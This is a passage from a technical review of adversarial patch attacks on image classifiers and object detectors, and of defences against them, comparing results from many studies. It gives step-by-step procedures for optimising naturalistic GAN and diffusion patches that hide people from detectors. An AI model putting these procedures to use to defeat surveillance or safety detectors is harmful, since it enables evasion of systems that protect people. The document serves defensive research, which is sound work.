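| Exhaustive search over the large masks | 51.6% |

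The greedy search gets nearly all the benefit of the exhaustive one. Drawing random masks from the same set used in testing does not help, so the gain comes from choosing harmful mask positions rather than from familiarity with the masks. Clean accuracy fell only slightly under Greedy Cutout, from 80.8 to 80.1 per cent. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, certification with a finer set of 36 masks rose from 58.1 to 62.3 per cent.

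This training reduces the harm from covering part of the image but doesn't directly address the harm from what the patch contains. PatchCleanser's guarantee comes from the classifier and the masking together, and the classifier on its own may depend on a patch's content as much as before. Saha and colleagues did not attack their classifiers directly with optimized patches. The nearest evidence is Rao and colleagues' model trained on random squares, which fared badly. However, those squares had random colours instead of a blank fill, and Rao and colleagues did not search for the worst places to put them.

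Saha and colleagues point out that blank masks add long edges to the picture, and that these edges interact with their surroundings to influence the classifier. They give this as a reason for searching by loss instead of covering the region that looks most important. A network trained on blank squares could in principle learn to recognize them, and a test that uses the same squares would not reveal this.

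### Optimized rectangles and other shapes

Wu and colleagues used a grey rectangle to find a harmful position, then searched for harmful content to put there. They call this a rectangular occlusion attack. Trying every position is slow, so they also used a faster version that tries the grey rectangle only at the 10 or 30 positions where the picture's gradients are largest.

Some networks were trained with rectangles covering about 5 per cent of a traffic-sign picture or 10 per cent of a face, then tested against attacks of other shapes. One test used small stickers on stop signs, optimized for a thousand steps. A network without patch training recognized 25 per cent of the signs, the best network trained on faint changes to the whole picture recognized 42.5 per cent, and the best network trained with rectangles recognized 90.5 per cent. Adversarial training in general therefore does not give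 this protection.

The training that improved robustness also lowered accuracy on a wider set of clean traffic signs from 98.7 to 92.5 per cent, whereas Rao and colleagues' models had no such loss. Some of the drop may have occurred because Wu and colleagues let the rectangle cover the centre of the sign, where it can hide what identifies the sign.

Another test put optimized patterns on eyeglass frames, which cover 6.5 per cent of the face picture. Networks trained on faint changes fell below 40 per cent accuracy under strong attacks, while those trained with rectangles were far more robust. Wu and colleagues also tried a large triangle, a combination of triangles and a circle, and a heart that covered 8 per cent of the face. The benefit of the rectangle training carried over to all of these shapes, so the networks had evidently not learned to look for the outline of a rectangle.

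These tests provide much less evidence about the role of the patch's content, because in all of them an optimizer set the pixels freely inside the mask. The sticker attack starts from random noise and changes each pixel by a fixed signed step, while the eyeglass attack starts from the most harmful of five plain colours and changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient. This difference makes the success on eyeglasses mild evidence against a shortcut that works only for patches optimized from noise in signed steps. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a test with a plain colour, random values or an ordinary picture left in the region. The grey rectangle appears only as a step in the attack, with no separate accuracy figure.

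Wu and colleagues' tests with universal patches, which varied in size and sat at random places on the faces, hint at how many errors come from a patch's content rather than from covering the face. When the patches covered 20 per cent of the picture, a network without patch training was right 9.8 per cent of the time. Two networks trained with 70 × 70 rectangles were right 63.2 and 92.2 per cent of the time, and they differed only in whether training had searched every position for the rectangle or used the faster search. Since one of them reached 92.2 per cent, most faces can still be recognized with a fifth of the picture covered. Many of the first network's errors therefore probably come from the patch's content, unless that network was also worse at using what remained visible. At 25 per cent coverage every version got fewer than half the faces right, and without a neutral fill for comparison,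 it is unclear how many of those errors came from covering the face.

In the appendices, networks trained with rectangles were also somewhat more robust to an attack that changes scattered single pixels. This is hard to explain as learning to ignore covered regions, because the attack doesn't cover any. The networks could have gained this robustness by discounting isolated, high-contrast pixels or by becoming less sensitive to small details in general.

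### Patches that start as noise or as pictures

*Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) comes closest to directly testing the effect of training content. Its method keeps a stock of 1,000 patches throughout training. For each training picture, it draws five patches from the stock, picks the most harmful, improves it with five gradient steps and trains the network on the result. It then moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved version. A stored patch can thus accumulate many optimization steps and adapt as the network changes. Each patch also has its own target label and step size, so that the patches don't all turn into the same pattern.

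Metzen and colleagues trained one version with a stock of patches that began as random noise and another with a stock that began as shrunken training pictures, keeping the network and the rest of the procedure the same. They used Tiny ImageNet, which has 64 × 64 pixel pictures in 200 classes, and patches of 24 × 24 pixels, about 14 per cent of the picture. They then attacked the trained networks with new universal patches, optimized for 2,500 steps with many combinations of settings. Some attacks started from noise and some from pictures, and others passed the patch through a filter that removes high spatial frequencies.

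The table shows accuracy averaged over five training runs. It includes an older method, universal adversarial training, which keeps a single patch and updates it by one gradient step per batch.

| Training | Clean | Noise-started patch | Picture-started patch | Filtered patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patches | 55% | 3% | 3% | 7% |
| One evolving patch | 49% | 41% | 9% | 15% |
| 1,000 patches, started from noise | 58% | 56% | 32% | 26% |
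| 1,000 patches, started from pictures | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% |

Both versions of the new method do equally well against patches that start from noise. When the attack starts from a picture, the noise-trained network drops to 32 per cent, while the picture-trained one stays at 55 per cent. Training from pictures therefore carries over to noise, but the reverse is only partly true, and a test that used only patches started from noise would miss this difference.

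The noise-trained network has therefore learned a response that depends on the kind of patch it saw, as expected if it relies on the patch-texture shortcut. The shortcut can't be the whole explanation, though, because the network gains 29 points against picture-started patches, as well as 53 points against noise-started ones, compared with a network trained without patches. It seems to have learned a broad resistance to patches and an additional resistance specific to noise-started ones. The network trained on one evolving patch is closer to a pure shortcut, gaining 38 points against noise-started patches and only 6 against picture-started ones.

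The filtered attack's results also raise the possibility of gradient masking. Metzen and colleagues note that filtering should in principle weaken the attack, because it leaves fewer patches to choose from. Yet filtered patches cut the noise-trained network's accuracy to 26 per cent, while unfiltered patches that started from noise left it at 56 per cent. The unfiltered attack must have missed harmful patches that it could have produced, or nearly so. A texture rule that switches off abruptly would have this effect.

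The filter may be milder than it sounds, so the filtered column may not be a good test of smooth patches. A row of 24 pixels can hold at most 12 cycles of dark and light, and the filter's cut-off is 12. If the cut-off counts cycles across the patch, fine stripes along the rows or columns would pass through, and the filter would remove only fine diagonal detail, roughly a fifth of all the frequency components. Metzen and colleagues suggest that filtering makes the optimization better behaved, which may matter more here than how smooth the patches are.

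In the same experiments, ordinary adversarial training, with fresh noise for every picture and five gradient steps, reached only 6 per cent accuracy against noise-started patches. The procedure drew step sizes from a wide range with a median of about 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1. In half of the training patches, five steps therefore moved each value by less than 2 per cent of that scale. Those patches were still essentially random noise, and the result agrees with what Rao and colleagues found for random squares.

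Rao and colleagues also started their patches from noise and didn't try attacks that start from pictures. This is an obvious gap, because Metzen and colleagues found that a network can look robust against long attacks that start from noise, yet lose nearly half its accuracy when the starting point changes.

Metzen and colleagues also tested traffic light detectors, with a patch covering 0.45 per cent of the scene. They measured performance by mean average precision, which penalizes both missed and false detections. The attack lowered an ordinary detector's score from 0.41 to 0.09. Detectors with meta adversarial training still scored 0.35 when the patches started from noise and 0.38 when they started from pictures, so the starting content mattered much less than it did for the classifiers.

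The patches that did mislead the trained detectors often looked like traffic lights. One would expect such patches to still work against a detector that discounts meaningless patterns. Occlusion invariance is also desirable only up to a point, because a detector that ignored anything resembling a traffic light would miss the real ones.

### A fixed stock of patches

Metzen and colleagues' patches keep changing during training, but detectors are often trained on patches made beforehand. *IPG* (Incremental Patch Generation) describes a faster way to make a varied set of these. The method optimizes a patch on a random sample of about 550 pictures, saves it, and continues from the saved patch on a new sample. This produced 25 patches in 113 hours, whereas the conventional method took 49 hours to make one. The researchers then trained a YOLOv5 detector on pictures of which half were clean and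 half had patches from a set of 50 made this way.

They measured the share of objects that the detector missed. The first patch type below is unoptimized noise.

| Patch | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 52.5% | 17.8% |
| Patches from the training set | 62.1% | 16.2% |
| New patches, optimized against the tested detector | 62.1% | 58.8% |

Training nearly eliminated the harm from the patches it used but hardly reduced the harm from new ones. The researchers interpret the result for random noise as robustness to general occlusion, but this is doubtful because their patches start as random noise, so the detector may have been trained on similar noise. A plain grey square or an everyday object would have been a more informative test.

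These figures also fit poorly with the idea that the detector learned to discount anything with the texture of an optimized patch. The new patches came from the same procedure and presumably looked similarly busy, so such a detector should have resisted them. The detector more likely learned something narrower about the particular patches in its training set, since training on a fixed set does little to make it learn more.

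In *IPG*, the trained detector's mean average precision was higher on pictures with the training patches (0.755) than on clean pictures (0.468). Covering part of a scene should make detection harder, and before training the patches did lower the score, from 0.470 to 0.263. The clean and patched scores may come from different sets of pictures. Or the trained detector may have used the patches as a cue for where to look, which is the leak that Li and colleagues tried to prevent. With new patches optimized against the trained detector, the score was only 0.300, so if the detector did use the patches as a cue, the optimization removed most of that cue.

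## Defences built to recognize patches and defences built to ignore any content

Accuracy alone doesn't show which rule a network has learned. In some defences, the rule is known because the designers chose it. Some of these defences detect patches and erase them, while others cover parts of the image in turn without checking what is there. Their results show what test data to expect from each kind of rule, but they don't show which rule patch adversarial training teaches, because that training rewards correct answers regardless of the rule that produces them.

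### A frequency rule written by hand

*Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing* (Feng, Jha and Prakash, 2022) describes a program with a rule similar to the patch-texture shortcut. The program slides an 8 × 8 pixel window over the picture and measures how much fine detail there is at each position. If a large, roughly rectangular area has a lot of fine detail throughout, and a depth map shows no edges there, the program paints the area black before passing the picture to the detector. Two more rules deal with clusters of bright, varied colours and with colours that rarely occur in the training pictures.

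In a driving simulator, patches lowered the detector's mean average precision from 44.67 to 19.33 per cent, and the three rules together restored it to 44.33. Feng and colleagues then tried attacks adapted to the rules, such as a grey patch divided by a white cross. Against these, the frequency rule alone left the score at 18.33 per cent, no better than no defence, and the colour rules raised it to 38.00. A texture rule that works almost perfectly on the expected patch can therefore fail completely on a slightly different one.

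### Recognition learned from examples

*Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) trains a detector to recognize patches as an additional object class. It builds on YOLOv2, a fast detector. For each candidate box, YOLOv2 predicts a position, a size, a confidence that the box contains an object, and a score for each class. With 20 classes, that makes 25 numbers per box. The modified version, Ad-YOLO, adds a 26th for "patch" and is trained to detect both the patch and the person carrying it.

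The training patches all came from one attack, AdvPatch. Ji and colleagues ran it 20 times in total against YOLOv2 and three retrained versions of it, and saved ten patches from each run. They trained on 160 of these patches and kept 40 for testing. Average precision (AP) for people in new pictures was 78.70 per cent with the training patches and 77.82 per cent with the held-out ones. This small difference is weak evidence that the defence generalizes, because the held-out patches came from the same attack and possibly from the same runs.

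When Ji and colleagues attacked each detector directly, Ad-YOLO scored 80.31 per cent and YOLOv2 scored 33.93. But the direct attack harmed Ad-YOLO less than the 40 held-out patches, which were made against other models, and this suggests that it missed some of Ad-YOLO's weaknesses. Ad-YOLO also sometimes found a person without reporting the patch, so it is unclear how far it relies on recognizing the patch.

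*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) introduces SAC, a defence that relies more clearly on recognizing patches. SAC runs as a separate step before an unchanged detector. A segmenter, a network that labels individual pixels, marks those that appear to belong to a patch. A second procedure completes the marked shape, and SAC paints the result black.

The completion step is guaranteed to cover the whole patch only if the segmenter recognizes the patch accurately enough. Suppose a patch covers 100 × 100 pixels, and the segmenter misses 800 of them and wrongly marks 300 elsewhere. Its map is wrong at 1,100 pixels, or 11 per cent of the patch's area. If the tolerance is 15 per cent, SAC blacks out every 100 × 100 square that differs from the map by at most 1,500 pixels, so the true patch is covered. If the segmenter marks nothing, the error is 100 per cent and the patch stays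 in the picture.

Liu and colleagues trained the segmenter on 55,000 pictures with ready-made patches, then on patches optimized against the segmenter itself. This second stage resembles patch adversarial training, except that the network has to find the patch instead of the object. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, they measured mean average precision under adaptive attacks with patches of 100 × 100 pixels:

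| Defence | Score under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Patch adversarial training of the detector | 18.6% |
| Segmenter trained on ready-made patches | 18.7% |
| Segmenter also trained on patches made against it | 40.5% |
| The same with shape completion | 44.0% |

Adversarial training can therefore greatly strengthen a network that recognizes patches. In this study, the explicit recognizer also did much better than the adversarially trained detector, which evidently had not learned to recognize patches as well on its own. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the detector was trained against 30-step attacks but tested against 200-step ones.

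The segmenter's training could not have worked with a perfect search for the worst patch. An attacker with full control of the region can restore the original pixels, and no segmenter can detect a patch in an image identical to the clean one. If gradient ascent often found such patches, the segmenter would learn to mark ordinary scenery. The training is useful only because the search mostly returns patches that look different from ordinary content, so harmful patches that look natural remain largely untested.

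Liu and colleagues also tested SAC on circular, triangular and other patch shapes, and on patches from two attack methods not used in training. SAC still scored above 40 per cent on COCO against both methods, but these methods, too, could set the patch's pixels to any value.

The third recognizer, *NAPGuard*, targets naturalistic patches. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained a detector whose only class is "patch" on a dataset with 15 naturalistic patches and 10 others. During training, they also showed it a sharpened copy of each picture and penalized differences between the network's internal responses to the two versions. At test time, NAPGuard blurs regions that appear to contain mainly natural detail, so that a patch stands out more.

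Across three naturalistic attacks, NAPGuard detected patches with an average precision of 91.0 per cent, compared with 52.9 per cent for an ordinary patch detector. Blurring alone added only 1.1 points, so nearly all of the gain came from the changes to training.

### Recovery under optimized and naturalistic patches

Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences, including these three, on 94 types of patch made with 13 attacks against 11 detectors. They pasted each patch into 1,000 pictures to make a dataset of 94,000 images called APDE (Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation). Their main tests use patches made to attack the detector without taking the defence into account. They measured AP50 for people, which counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half.

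The table gives the undefended AP50 under five attacks and the points each defence recovered. AdvPatch, T-SEA and TC-EGA produce patches that don't have to look natural. GNAP and DM-NAP use image generators to produce pictures of dogs. PAD, included for comparison, looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings and was not trained on examples of patches.

| Attack | No defence | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard | PAD |
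|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | +12.22 | +19.73 | +42.64 | +36.98 |
| TC-EGA | 44.41 | +14.34 | +19.91 | +23.79 | +28.37 |
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | +18.48 | +23.45 | +40.47 | +34.47 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | −0.01 | +2.00 | +7.78 | +9.67 |
| DM-NAP | 71.23 | +0.19 | +0.93 | +2.78 | +13.36 |

SAC and Ad-YOLO helped against the first three attacks but barely helped against the two naturalistic ones. However, the naturalistic patches did much less harm even without a defence, so there was less to recover. The 11 detectors averaged an AP50 of 92.70 on clean pictures. Relative to that rough upper limit, AdvPatch lowered AP50 by about 59 points and GNAP by only 19.

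SAC recovered 31 per cent of the points lost to AdvPatch and none of those lost to GNAP, while Ad-YOLO recovered 40 and 10 per cent. Both defences therefore did worse against GNAP, even allowing for GNAP being the weaker attack. PAD recovered 59 per cent under AdvPatch, 50 per cent under GNAP and 62 per cent under DM-NAP. So at least 13 of the points lost to DM-NAP were recoverable, but SAC recovered almost none of them.

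Even perfect erasure of the patch could not recover the part of the person it hides, so some of the 19 points lost to GNAP may be due to occlusion. If so, the highest achievable score is below 92.70. Zheng and colleagues don't report a score with a plain square in place of the patch, which would have shown how many points are lost to occlusion.

They do measure how well each defence located the patches, regardless of how much harm a patch did. The score is the area shared by the true patch and the marked region, divided by the total area the two cover. SAC scored 20.92 per cent under AdvPatch and 0.07 per cent under GNAP, while Ad-YOLO scored 17.85 and 4.61 per cent. Both defences evidently missed most of GNAP's naturalistic patches.

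Ad-YOLO's best result, against AdvPatch, may partly reflect familiarity, because AdvPatch supplied its original training patches. The recognizers also miss some patches that were not designed to look natural. Under AdvCloak, an attack that allows for the bending of cloth, AP50 was 4.17 with SAC and 18.29 with Ad-YOLO, but 59.04 with PAD. SAC therefore doesn't recognize everything that looks like an optimized patch.

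Metzen and colleagues' network, adversarially trained on patches that started from noise, still gained 29 points against patches that started from pictures, while SAC gained nothing against GNAP. A network that only recognized patches the way SAC does would probably have shown a sharper drop, although the picture-started patches did not have to keep looking like pictures.

Adaptive attacks give conflicting results for SAC. Liu and colleagues found that its score on COCO fell only from 45.0 to 44.0 when the attacker also targeted the segmenter, but Zheng and colleagues found it easy to bypass. PAD held up well in Zheng and colleagues' tests, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of computing useful gradients through PAD's large segmentation model. That result may reflect gradient masking, so it is weak evidence that no patch can fool PAD.

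### High frequencies or unfamiliar patches

Researchers disagree about why recognizers miss naturalistic patches. Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that the harmful part of a patch lies mainly in its high frequencies. They say naturalistic patches are harder to recognize because their high-frequency content is similar to that of their surroundings. Their evidence includes a histogram comparing clean pictures with pictures carrying AdvPatch or GNAP patches. The AdvPatch pictures differ more from the clean ones than the GNAP pictures do, especially at high frequencies.

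Zheng and colleagues made similar histograms for five attacks and found little difference in high frequencies between naturalistic patches and the rest. They concluded that naturalistic patches are difficult to defend against because their data distribution differs from that of the patches the defences learned from.

Neither set of histograms can settle the question, because histograms of this kind record how strong an image's frequency components are but not how they line up. Scrambling the alignment in a photograph of a dog while keeping the strength of every frequency produces an image that looks like cloudy noise but has the same histogram. Similar histograms are therefore evidence against a simple rule that measures the amount of fine detail, but a network could still rely on particular patterns of fine detail.

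Another problem with the plots in Zheng and colleagues' supplement is that their horizontal axis appears to show the strength of each component, although its ends are labelled as high and low frequency. High-frequency components tend to be weak in ordinary photographs, but a patch looks busy because its high-frequency components are strong. Sorting by strength could therefore hide the difference the plots are meant to show.

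The supposedly busy patches that the naturalistic ones are compared with had already been smoothed to some extent. Zheng and colleagues include a penalty on total variation in their general formula for making patches, and AdvPatch uses one as well. The histograms might look different for patches like those of Rao and colleagues, which start as noise and have no such penalty.

To measure how unfamiliar the patches are, Zheng and colleagues use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard way of comparing two sets of images. A network trained on ordinary photographs turns each image into a long list of numbers, called features. For each set one computes the mean μ of these lists and their covariance Σ, which records how the features vary and vary together. The distance is

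FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If one set has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has 8 and 3, the distance is 9 + 4 = 13.

For patches made against Faster R-CNN, another common detector, the distances fit the argument well. AdvPatch is 57 from T-SEA and 68 from TC-EGA, but 149 from GNAP and 152 from DM-NAP, the two naturalistic patches. These two are also further from clean pictures (156 to 159) than the other three are (91 to 127), so by this measure, at least, they don't escape notice by resembling ordinary scenes.

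The pattern does not hold for patches made against YOLOv2. GNAP is at a distance of 97 from AdvPatch, while TC-EGA, which isn't naturalistic, is at 142. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this exception and note that TC-EGA also evades some defences on YOLOv2, where NAPGuard's AP50 was 47.48 under TC-EGA and 68.44 under AdvPatch. The exception supports their broader claim that unfamiliar patches are hard to recognize, but it weakens the link with naturalness.

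A large FID doesn't rule out frequency as the cause, because the network's features respond to fine texture as well as to shapes and colours. Zheng and colleagues also measured distances between attacks rather than from each attack to the patches a given defence had learned from, and the dataset has only one patch for each pairing of attack and detector.

NAPGuard's success with sharpened copies is equally ambiguous. Training with them raised AP on GNAP patches from 68.0 to 88.0 per cent, but it also raised AP on AdvCloak patches, which Wu, Wang and colleagues class as non-naturalistic, from 59.9 to 91.2 per cent. They didn't test other alterations, such as recolouring, so the benefit may come from greater variety in training and have little to do with high frequencies. A better test would change a patch's frequency content and keep everything else as similar as possible, as some studies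 of smooth patches attempt to do.

The two explanations also overlap. A recognizer trained on finely textured patches may fail on a patch showing a dog because the dog lacks that texture, which also puts the patch outside the training distribution. The evidence favours the broader claim that recognizers fail on patches unlike their training examples, but it doesn't show which difference matters.

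### Retraining on more kinds of patch

If the defences fail because the patches are unfamiliar, training on more varied patches should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on APDE, leaving out AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, two attacks designed for clothing. The table shows AP50 before and after retraining, rounded to one decimal place.

| Attack | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
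| AdvPatch | 56.5 → 73.3 | 65.5 → 72.1 | 78.5 → 85.1 |
| GNAP | 70.0 → 76.9 | 72.9 → 78.5 | 79.0 → 85.4 |
| DM-NAP | 68.5 → 76.5 | 69.3 → 76.8 | 71.4 → 85.7 |
| AdvCloak (held out) | 4.2 → 71.3 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 52.2 → 73.2 |
| AdvTshirt (held out) | 34.3 → 64.5 | 8.2 → 37.5 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

The average gain across all seven attacks tested, including T-SEA and TC-EGA, was 15.09 points. SAC's 67-point gain against AdvCloak accounts for about 3 of those points by itself. Ad-YOLO gained only 4 points against the same attack, so broader training doesn't help every recognizer equally.

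The results for AdvCloak and AdvTshirt show that recognizers can generalize to new attacks. But neither attack makes naturalistic patches, and GNAP and DM-NAP, which do, were both in the retraining data. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a recognizer trained only on other kinds of patch can spot naturalistic ones.

Retraining on APDE changes the number of pictures as well as their variety. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison of datasets, retraining on APRICOT, which has 60 types of patch but only 1,011 photographs, lowered NAPGuard's AP50 under AdvCloak from 52.21 to 43.85. Retraining SAC on the dataset behind NAPGuard, which has 25 types and 9,266 pictures, raised SAC's AP50 from 4.17 to 63.19. So the number of patch types isn't decisive by itself. To isolate the effect of variety, one would have to retrain on as many pictures as APDE has, with patches from a single attack.

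### Learning from a single patch

*The Unseen Adversaries* studies the opposite extreme, a recognizer trained on one patch. Its task is simpler than SAC's because it only has to detect whether a picture contains a patch. The study applies the ten patches of ImageNet-Patch to pictures from ImageNet and COCO. It then trains a simple classifier on features from a pretrained network to separate clean pictures from those with one particular patch.

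When the test used the same patch on new pictures, the best combination was VGG16, a convolutional network, with the AdaBoost classifier, which was right about 99 per cent of the time on both COCO and ImageNet. When the test used the other nine patches, a vision transformer with a different classifier had the best average, 79.9 per cent on COCO and 76.9 per cent on ImageNet. AdaBoost was among the classifiers whose accuracy fell the most, which made it a poor choice for unfamiliar patches.

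Accuracy also depended on which patch the recognizer was trained on. With VGG16 features and the classifier that generalized best, average accuracy on the other COCO patches ranged from 59 to 80 per cent. If half of the test pictures were clean, guessing would score 50 per cent, so training on the least useful patch gave results only a little better than guessing.

All ten patches came from the same procedure and targeted the same three networks. If optimized patches shared one obvious texture, a recognizer might have learned it from a single example. The drop suggests that recognizers tend to learn features of the individual patch unless training pushes them toward more general ones. Generating new patches for every batch provides that pressure, but a fixed stock like the one in *IPG* provides little.

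### Masking without looking at the content

PatchCleanser, the masking defence from Saha and colleagues' experiments, relies on at least one of its masks hiding the patch and never tries to recognize it. The difficulty is working out which masked image's prediction to trust.

If all the single masks give the same answer, PatchCleanser returns it. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and pairs it with every mask in the set. If all of these pairs give the same answer as the first mask alone, PatchCleanser returns that answer. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

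Suppose a picture of a stop sign consists of four cells, a patch can fill one cell, and each of four masks covers one cell. Before any attack, the classifier outputs "stop" with any one or any two cells covered. It is correct in all ten cases, which certifies the picture.

Now suppose an attacker puts a patch in cell 2, and the classifier answers "speed limit" whenever the patch is visible. It answers "speed limit" with cell 1, 3 or 4 covered, and "stop" only with cell 2 covered. Although "stop" is outvoted three to one, PatchCleanser keeps cell 2 covered and applies every mask again. The patch is hidden each time, so the original check already included all these cases. The answer is always "stop", so PatchCleanser accepts it.

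A more cautious attacker might design the patch to cause an error only when cell 1 is covered, which makes "speed limit" the dissenting answer. When PatchCleanser also covers cell 2, it hides the patch and the answer returns to "stop". Because the dissenting answer changed, PatchCleanser returns the majority answer, which is correct.

The argument works for any content in cell 2, because the mask that hides the patch always produces a picture from the original check. The complete system is therefore occlusion invariant for a certified picture and a patch that fits under one mask. The classifier inside it is not occlusion invariant, since the patch in the first example fooled it three times out of four, but testing only the system's final answers would not reveal this.

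*DorPatch* identifies two assumptions behind the method. The classifier has to give consistent, correct answers when masks cover parts of a clean picture, and one mask has to be able to hide the whole patch. Meeting one assumption makes the other harder to meet, because larger masks can hide larger patches but also remove more of the object. The paper's attack breaks the second assumption by spreading its patch widely over the picture, and it can even make PatchCleanser certify a wrong answer.

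Even small patches can require masks that hide much of the picture. In Saha and colleagues' nine-mask version, a patch covering 3 per cent of the picture is about 39 pixels wide, but each mask is 100 pixels wide. Two masks can cover up to 40 per cent of the picture, and the classifier must still recognize the object. Even in their best result, more than a third of ImageNet pictures had no guarantee, including some that the classifier gets wrong without any masks.

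Masking also takes more computation. With nine masks, PatchCleanser runs the classifier nine times if all the predictions match, and up to nine more times for each mask whose prediction differs from the majority.

On certified pictures, all of such a defence's losses come from covering the scene, and none come from the patch's content. SAC, by contrast, covers almost nothing unless it recognizes a patch. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, it left the average AP50 on clean pictures unchanged at 92.70 but gave no protection against a patch it failed to recognize.

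For detectors, ObjectSeeker similarly masks the image without first locating the patch. Zheng and colleagues compared it with the recognizers SAC and NAPGuard on T-SEA patches. With YOLOv3 and one patch, AP50 was 32.20 without a defence, 61.92 with SAC, 69.16 with ObjectSeeker and 87.37 with NAPGuard. Adding a second patch lowered AP50 by 0.25 points with ObjectSeeker, 2.14 with NAPGuard and 3.41 with SAC.

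These scores measure performance under one attack, T-SEA, which NAPGuard handles especially well. They are not certified accuracy, which would count only the objects that no permitted patch could hide. It would be more useful to compare ObjectSeeker and the recognizers on GNAP and DM-NAP. There, a defence that ignores content should keep its advantage over an undefended detector only to the extent that errors come from the patch's content rather than from its covering the person.

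## Naturalistic and generated patches against adversarially trained models

SAC and Ad-YOLO, two defences that recognize patches by design, missed most patches that look like pictures of dogs. If a model learns the same kind of recognition from patch adversarial training, these patches should fool it too. In most of the relevant tests, however, the attacker made the naturalistic patch against an undefended model and never adapted it to the defence, so these tests can easily overstate the defence's robustness.

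### Searching a generator's inputs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture. During training, a second network learns to distinguish these pictures from real photographs, and the generator learns to make that harder. After training, most lists produce a plausible picture, so an attacker can search over lists instead of pixels.

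*Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021) uses the image generator BigGAN to search for naturalistic patches that hide people from detectors.

1. The attacker draws a list z of 120 numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. BigGAN, set to produce dogs, turns it into a patch of 128 × 128 pixels.
2. The attacker pastes the patch onto the clothing of every person in a batch of eight photographs and runs the detector.
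3. For each photograph, the attacker takes the box with the highest product of two probabilities: that the box contains an object, and that the object is a person. The loss is the average of these products plus a small penalty on the patch's total variation.
4. The gradient runs back through the detector and the generator to z, and each of the 120 numbers moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
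5. The attacker clips any number that has left the range from −τ to τ, then returns to step 2.

The limit τ controls how natural the patch looks. BigGAN was trained on input vectors whose entries almost all lie between −4 and 4, and vectors far outside that range produce stranger images. Hu and colleagues usually set τ to 50, which lets the search go well outside the range. They made five patches with different limits and asked ten people to rank them. The patches ranked as less natural were stronger attacks.

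*Diffusion to Confusion* replaces the GAN with Stable Diffusion, a model that produces a picture by removing noise in steps, guided by a text prompt. The attacker first generates an ordinary picture from a prompt such as "dog". In each round of the search, the attacker then mixes the current patch x₀ with fresh noise z:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t goes from 0 to 1,000, and the attack uses t = 500. Stable Diffusion then removes the noise in three steps under the same prompt. The attacker pastes the result onto people in images and runs the detector, and the gradient passes back through the detector and the three steps to x₀. With much less noise, the results look like those of the GAN attack, and with much more, the gradient vanishes.

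"Naturalistic" patches vary in how natural they look to people. In a survey of 24 people by Hu and colleagues, 62 to 75 per cent called each of their GAN patches natural. In a survey of 114 people for *Diffusion to Confusion*, GAN patches of this kind got 14 per cent of the votes and the diffusion patches got 69 per cent. A model that resists a GAN patch may therefore be resisting a patch that most people would also find odd.

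### Why the constraint usually weakens the attack

An attacker who sets pixels freely could choose any image that a generator can produce, along with a great many others. With a perfect search, restricting the attacker to the generator's images could therefore never make an attack stronger. *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) compares the 196,608 pixel values of a 256 × 256 patch with the 128 inputs of its generator.

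A second reason, according to Hu and colleagues, is that detectors train on large collections of photographs and learn to ignore most distortions that occur naturally. The more natural a patch looks, the more it resembles the distortions the detector ignores.

The table combines Hu and colleagues' scores for undefended detectors with those from *Diffusion to Confusion*. Both treat the detector's output on unpatched pictures as the correct answer, so the score without a patch is 100.

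| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 72.66 | 64.74 | 61.54 |
| GAN dog, made against the tested detector | 12.06 | 8.67 | 42.47 |
| Diffusion patch, made against the tested detector | 11.62 | 8.45 | 37.81 |
| AdvPatch, made against YOLOv2 | 2.13 | 3.25 | 39.41 |

YOLOv2 offers the fairest comparison, because all three attacks targeted it directly. A grey patch lowers its score by 27 points through occlusion alone. Compared with the grey patch, the content of the GAN dog lowers the score by a further 61 points and the content of AdvPatch by a further 71, so the naturalistic patches are weaker but still do severe damage. By contrast, on Faster R-CNN the grey patch lowers the score by 38 points, and the content of the GAN dog lowers it by only 19 more.

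On YOLOv4-tiny, most of the score drop caused by a patch's content comes from optimizing it. An unoptimized generated picture left the score at 63.84, about the same as plain grey, while the optimized diffusion patch lowered it to 8.45. Looking natural doesn't always make a patch much weaker. When the search for a diffusion patch dropped the text prompt after the first picture, the patch stopped looking natural, but the score only fell to 8.21.

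This ranking of attacks applies to undefended detectors. If patch adversarial training mostly removes weaknesses to unnatural patterns, a naturalistic patch could become the stronger attack, as the smooth patch did in the toy example.

### How PBCAT trains a detector

PBCAT, the detector training method of Li and colleagues, has the most detailed results against patterns that differ from the training patches. It combines two changes to each training picture x:

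x_adv = Apply(δ_p ⊙ M, x) + δ_g

The patch change δ_p can shift a pixel by up to 64 levels out of 255, but only inside the mask M. The noise δ_g covers the whole image and can shift a pixel by at most 4 levels, too little for a person to notice.

To build the mask, PBCAT divides the square it has placed on an object into an eight-by-eight grid. It computes the gradient of the loss once for the whole picture and averages its size within each cell. The mask keeps the 32 cells with the largest averages, where a change should do the most harm. The other 32 keep their original pixels apart from the faint noise. This single computation covers every object in the picture, while location searches such as those of Rao and colleagues would need many runs for each object.

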